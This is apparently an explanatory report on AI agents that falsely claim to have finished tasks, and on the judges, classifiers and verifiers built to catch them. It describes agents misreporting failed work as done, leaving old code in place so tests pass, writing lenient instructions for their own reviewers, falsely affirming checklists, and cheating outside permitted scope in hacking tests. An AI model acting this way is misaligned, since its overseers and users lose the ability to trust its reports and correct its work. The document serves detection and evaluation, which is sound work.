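| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36% | 44% | 21% |

The 616 false successes make up about 6% of all runs. They are rare in telecom, where the simulated customer can check and change the phone's settings and tell the agent that the phone still has no service. Advani suggests that this independent check discourages false claims, but telecom is the only domain in the data with such a check, and it differs from the others in other ways too.

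The share of failures that were false successes also varied widely by model. It was 13% for GPT-5.2 and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model that reasons at length before it answers. In its false successes, Qwen tended to reason that the action should have worked, without checking whether it had.

The figure for AppWorld is higher, at 75.8% of failures, but it covers only selected runs. Advani left out two of the four agent designs because they always report success when they finish. The other two falsely reported success in 1,425 runs and correctly reported failure in 454. They also stopped without reporting anything in 1,042 runs, which the figure excludes. If all of those runs failed, as seems likely, the agents falsely claimed success in about 49% of their failures. These agents used old models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.

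Newer agents still claim to have finished tasks they failed. In *RUIBench* (2026), where coding agents operate robots, 82% of Claude Code's failed attempts and 71% of those by OpenAI's Codex ended with a claim of completion. *CodeActionBench* (2026), another robot benchmark, found lower rates. OpenAI's Astra claimed success in 3 of its 20 failures, and Claude Opus did so in 13 of 38 with one set-up and 11 of 41 with another. Some of these failed attempts ran out of budget before the agent could claim anything, which lowers the rates.

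### Why judges miss false success

Advani gave five judge models the records of about 300 τ²-bench runs and asked whether the agent had completed the task. The judges were tested in five setups: with the whole record, with a checklist, step by step, without the agent's last message, and without any of the agent's own text. The best AUROC was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 without the last message. It scored 0.58 with the message, and 0.63 when given the benchmark's full specification of the task, including the expected actions.

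Confident wording seems to be a large part of the problem. When neither agent had finished, but one claimed success and the other admitted failure, the judges rated the honest agent's work as less complete in roughly 70% to 82% of pairs. All five judges date from 2024 or 2025, so current models may do better.

The judges' best AUROC on AppWorld, 0.54, is much weaker evidence against them. The 200 test runs were 100 false successes and 100 honest failures, and the judges were again asked whether the agent had completed its task. It never had, so a perfect judge would answer no every time and get an AUROC of 0.5.

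Advani also trained simple classifiers that count words and word pairs. On τ²-bench tasks that were not in their training data, they distinguished false successes from real ones with an AUROC of about 0.83. A neural network with 184 million parameters did no better. On AppWorld, the classifiers counted the agent's calls to apps and reached 0.95, but only at separating false claims from honest admissions of failure.

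The way runs were labeled may partly explain the τ²-bench result. A failed run counted as a false success only if its last message contained a phrase such as "has been" or "successfully" and no admission of failure, while a successful run could end in any way. Those phrases are also among the classifier's most useful clues. Removing its top 30 clues or hiding the last message barely changed the score. But these checks seem to have used the same tasks for training and testing, so the classifier might have learned which tasks agents tend to fail.

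### Checking the claim of four to eight times more catches

Advani reports that the classifier finds four to eight times as many false successes as the best judge for the same amount of human review. If people review the 10% of runs that look most suspicious, the classifier's flags catch 72% of the false successes and the judge's catch 13%. Half of the classifier's flags are correct, compared with 58% of the judge's.

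These figures reveal how common false successes were in each test, because

share of false successes = flag rate × precision / recall

where precision is the share of flags that are correct and recall is the share of false successes caught. For the classifier this gives 0.10 × 0.50 / 0.72, or about 7%. For the judge it gives 0.10 × 0.58 / 0.13, or about 45%. The results at the other flag rates imply nearly the same shares. The classifier's test therefore had the natural mix of runs, while the judge's came from a small set with almost as many false successes as real ones.

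When 45% of runs are false successes, flagging 10% of runs can catch at most 22% (10/45) of the false successes, even if every flag is correct. The judge caught 13%, more than half of that maximum. The classifier wasn't limited to flagging 10% of runs, so its 72% isn't comparable.

AUROC allows a fairer comparison because it doesn't depend on how common false successes are. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a judge with an AUROC of 0.64 would catch about 20% of false successes in the classifier's test, and a classifier with 0.83 would catch about 45%. The classifier probably is better, but by a factor of about two. (A recall of 72% would need an AUROC of about 0.94, which is what the classifier scored when the same tasks appeared in training and testing.)

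The classifier also transfers poorly. It scored at most about 0.69 when trained on airline conversations and tested on retail ones, or the reverse. Adding 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain raised the simplest version to 0.83. The classifier takes about a millisecond per run, compared with four seconds for a judge, so a company with some labelled conversations could use it to decide which runs to check properly. Half of its flags are false alarms, so it shouldn't reject work by itself.

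### Graders of web and computer-use agents

An agent that operates a browser or desktop leaves a record of its actions and what was on the screen. Graders of these records have improved a good deal since 2025. The studies below treat a successful run as the positive case, so precision is the share of accepted runs that succeeded, and recall is the share of successful runs that the grader accepted.

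*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad et al., 2025) compared 12 judges with expert labels on 1,302 runs by web agents. No judge had a precision above 70%, so at least 30% of the runs each judge marked as successful were failures. The judges often accepted the agent's reasoning as true. In one case, a user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent put the right cereal in the cart and stopped, but the judge wrote that the agent had purchased it. In another, an agent opened the second item in the first row but described it as the item in the second row, and the judge accepted that description.

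The benchmarks' own rule-based checks had a precision of 83.8% but accepted only 55.9% of real successes. One check rejected a full sentence naming Acadia National Park because it accepted only the park's name by itself.

Newer judges accept fewer failed runs as successful but miss more real successes. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested recent language-model judges on 292 of the same runs and found precision of 77% to 89% but recall of 35% to 65%. The judges still detected side effects poorly, with F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of 27% to 34%, so users can't rely on them to confirm that an agent changed nothing else.

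The design of the grader matters as well as the model. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, describe a grader from Microsoft called the Universal Verifier. It works in stages:

1. A model writes a rubric from the task alone, so the agent's behaviour can't influence the criteria.
2. It rates every screenshot for its relevance to each criterion and examines the most relevant ones.
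3. It scores the rubric with and without the screenshots, which exposes claims that the screenshots don't support.
4. It looks for side effects, such as a warranty that the user didn't ask for.
5. It decides whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.

On 106 runs labeled by outside annotators, the verifier accepted 8% of the failures, compared with 40% and 60% for two older judges. It missed 31% of the real successes. The published rates imply that about 17 of the 106 runs had succeeded, so the verifier accepted roughly 12 successes and 7 failures. On the researchers' own 140 runs, it accepted 1% of the failures, but they had used those runs to develop it.

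Rosset and colleagues also ran the older judges on GPT-5.2, the model their own judge uses. The stronger model mostly made one of the older judges stricter. On the 140 runs, its false-positive rate fell from 45% to 10%, but the share of successes it missed rose from 24% to 44%.

### Letting the grader look for itself

Screenshots often don't show whether a file was saved or a setting changed. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a grader called VAGEN that can gather more evidence. It starts with the last screenshot and a list of the agent's actions. If these aren't enough to judge the task, it looks at earlier screenshots, and if it still can't tell, it runs commands or operates the computer itself. For example, it can open the order page to check whether an agent bought a book.

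VAGEN does not receive the agent's plans, because a separate model first reduces the agent's text to what was on the screen and what the agent did. This filtering helped most with a weak agent, whose reasoning contained many errors.

VAGEN agreed with human verdicts on 92.9% of a Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent's runs on desktop tasks, compared with 84.7% for a judge that saw only the actions and the last 15 screenshots. When Cui and colleagues removed VAGEN's ability to investigate, its agreement with the benchmark's test scripts fell from 83.1% to 78.5%. They also trained a small agent using each grader as the reward. The agent's success rate rose from 22.4% to 34.3% with VAGEN and to 30.5% with the next best grader.

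The next table shows results from several of these studies and from *SeekJudge* (2026), which deliberately chose runs whose screenshots don't clearly show the outcome. The studies used different runs, so only rows from the same study are comparable.

| Study | Grader | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lù and colleagues | The benchmarks' own rules | 83.8% | 55.9% |
| Lù and colleagues | Most precise judge, GPT-4o | 69.8% | 83.1% |
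| *To Jev or Not to Jev* | Recent language-model judges | 77–89% | 35–65% |
| Cui and colleagues | Judge with actions and 15 screenshots | 87.7% | 89.5% |
| Cui and colleagues | VAGEN | 94.0% | 95.2% |
| *SeekJudge* | Human expert on unclear runs | 80.3% | 84.1% |

The figures can be even higher on some tasks. In *CUA-Universe* (2026), the judge accepted 480 runs. People who hadn't seen its scores confirmed 475 of them, and the other five were partly successful.

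Long records are harder to judge. *An Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that two older judges agreed with people less as runs grew longer, with some runs exceeding 100 screenshots. Adding more images does not necessarily help. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of using the same image budget on phone tasks. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, 16 fairly sharp screenshots gave 91.2% accuracy, while 192 blurry ones gave 86.6%. Extracting the evidence first may help more. In *EVIDENT* (2026), a judge agreed with people 89% to 97% of the time when given extracted evidence, and 58% to 72% when given the raw screenshots.

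All these comparisons use human judgments as the standard, but people disagree too. Two experts agreed on 89.3% of the runs that both labelled for *AgentRewardBench*, and Wang and colleagues' annotators agreed on 88.4%. When Rosset and colleagues showed annotators the Universal Verifier's reasoning, the annotators changed 16.6% of their verdicts, nearly always from success to failure because they had missed something. Rosset and colleagues also disputed 8 of 30 success labels from *AgentRewardBench*. Some of these disagreements reflect different standards, such as whether booking a table through another website counts. A grader that agrees with people 90% of the time may therefore be close to the limit of what such labels can measure.

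### Checks that repeat the agent's mistake

An agent that tests its own work before reporting may test the wrong thing. Turing, a company that sells training data, examined this with 45 of its hardest tasks for Terminal-Bench 3.0, a benchmark of command-line work. Park (2026), in *Terminal-Bench 3.0*, reports that ten combinations of model and software made 3,600 attempts, of which 2,980 failed through the agent's fault. In 65.4% of these failures, the agent ran a check, read it as a pass and declared success.

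| Agent's behaviour | Attempts that passed | Attempts that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Ran a check | 76.4% | 76.8% |
| Claimed success | 80.6% | 84.3% |
| Mentioned doubt or a gap | 7.1% | 3.7% |

Whether an agent had checked its work barely predicted whether the work was right. In one task, the output had to stay the same however the program divided its work. The agent ran the program 100 times and correctly reported 100 identical results, but every run divided the work the same way. The agent had misunderstood the requirement, so its program and its test were wrong in the same way.

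These are the company's own figures for tasks it chose for their difficulty, and a few tasks account for many of the failures. On easier work, an agent's tests may be better evidence. But *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes similar cases in ordinary programming. One agent passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded its changes to a different branch from the one the user's request depended on. Overstated success made up 69.3% of the misleading claims the study classified.

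A second judge can catch many false claims of completion without new evidence. In *RUIBench*, a fresh judge saw only the final camera images that the agent had already received. It recognised 70% of Claude Code's false claims and 81% of Codex's. The agents had made most of those claims without looking again after their last action.

### Apparent-success-seeking

In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt attributes this pattern to a learned, fairly general tendency to appear successful, which he calls apparent-success-seeking. He suspects that it comes from training on tasks that are hard to grade, where skipping a difficult part without mentioning it may have earned more reward than trying and visibly failing. He doesn't think the models are pursuing a deliberate plan, and he attributes most of the behaviour to a mixture of habits and motivated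 reasoning.

Greenblatt's evidence is mainly his own work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, often on long, difficult projects that the agents carried out on their own. In one case he asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a different way of handling simultaneous tasks. The agent wrote new versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because they still ran the old code. The agent described this as an "additive approach" that kept the program compatible. When Greenblatt asked directly whether it had done the conversion, it said it hadn't.

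He also found that AI reviewers help but are easy to mislead, for four main reasons:

- When the working agent starts the reviewer itself, it sometimes writes instructions that lead to a less critical review.
- The agent's write-up can persuade the reviewer, occasionally even when the reviewer has instructions to look for the exact kind of cheating that took place.
- Runs that cheat may look better than honest ones, so a reviewer's score can be a poor guide to real progress.
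- Reviewers miss more cheating when nobody tells them what kind to look for.

Greenblatt required agents to complete a checklist and then print a statement that they had done so before they could stop, but they sometimes printed it when it wasn't true. Splitting projects into smaller tasks and giving unfinished work to a new agent helped more. He estimates that remedies tailored to each problem solved about 80% of one problem and 50% of a related one, but they also made the work slower and more bloated.

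He estimated about a 70% chance that this behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year, and about a 45% chance that it would almost disappear. Both forecasts are for tasks as hard for future models as his tasks were for Opus. He expects similar problems to persist in work that even experts struggle to judge.

Many people at AI companies disagree with Greenblatt about how well current models behave. In its report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic called the model its best-aligned by a significant margin. Greenblatt replies that his use is unusual, that companies may improve their results on the measures they track more than the behaviour itself, and that commercial interests may influence their reports. He adds that Mythos Preview still cheated on about 20% of impossible tasks even when clearly told not to, a rate similar to that of earlier models.

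Measurements from other studies support much of what Greenblatt observed, including false claims of completion and judges that believe them. They provide weaker support for his view that models have a general drive to appear successful. A model that loses track of a long task or misreads a requirement would also claim success wrongly, and Greenblatt acknowledges that he often can't separate poor motivation from limited ability. The best evidence for his view is that agents readily admitted the gaps when he asked about them. This suggests the information was available when they wrote their reports, although a pointed question may also lead a model to look more carefully.

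### Cheating in 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute measured cheating in its tests of hacking ability. It counted a model as cheating if the model went outside the permitted scope or did something the rules prohibited. No prompt told the models to cheat. An AI monitor read the records, and because it could miss cases, the institute treats the measured rates as lower bounds. All five leading models cheated, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. When the testers asked about the cheating afterwards, the models described it as wrong less than half the time. Asking an agent whether it finished a particular step may therefore be more useful than asking whether it cheated.

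How often a model cheats depends heavily on the task. Greenblatt saw Opus 4.6 cheat in well over half of its runs on some very hard tasks that had no clear automatic test. Cheating is also different from false success, because an agent that misreads a request may report unfinished work as done without breaking any rule.

### An acceptance procedure

No study has tested the following procedure as a whole, but each step addresses a failure that the studies found. It starts with the checks that take the least effort, so that people spend their time on the cases those checks don't settle.

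The grader should first work from the original request and a log that the agent can't edit, then use the agent's report as a list of claims to test. Asking the agent to confess any problems can add to that list, but the grader shouldn't accept the work just because the agent confesses none.

**A grader should query the state.** A program could have counted in seconds how many of the 80 files the agent had opened. For a refund, it would look up the payment. A grader that investigates on its own should have read-only access so that it can't alter the evidence. It should also look for changes that nobody requested, since judges are poor at noticing them in screenshots.

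The user can repeat the key steps by running the program from a clean copy and writing at least one new test from the request, without looking at the agent's tests. For work with many similar parts, checking a random sample can expose large gaps. If an agent has opened only 11 of 80 files, the chance that it opened all five files in a random sample is about 1 in 50,000. Small gaps are much harder to find. If the agent skipped only 8 of the 80 files, a sample of five would miss all of them 58% of the time, and the user would have to check 24 files for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

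**A separate reviewer with specific instructions should judge the work.** The user or a fixed program should start the reviewer, because the working agent may ask for a gentle review. The reviewer should receive the request, the evidence, and instructions that name the likely problems. For a coding task, these might include new code that the program never uses, simulated results presented as real, and tests that pass without exercising the change. The reviewer should quote the evidence for each requirement before giving a verdict.

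Strict instructions can also make a reviewer invent requirements. *SCOUT* (2026) gives its reviewer a useful rule: if the final state meets the request, the task succeeded, even if the reviewer never saw the agent do the work. Where the procedure matters, such as getting a customer's consent before cancelling, the request should include it as a requirement.

People should check a random sample of accepted jobs as well as the suspicious ones, because a convincing false success won't look suspicious. They should reach their own verdict before reading the AI reviewer's reasoning, which may point to something they missed. If they check 60 accepted jobs and find 3 unfinished, the best estimate is that 5% of accepted jobs are unfinished, but the true rate could plausibly be from 1% to 14%. Checking a smaller sample of rejected jobs would show how often the procedure rejects finished work.
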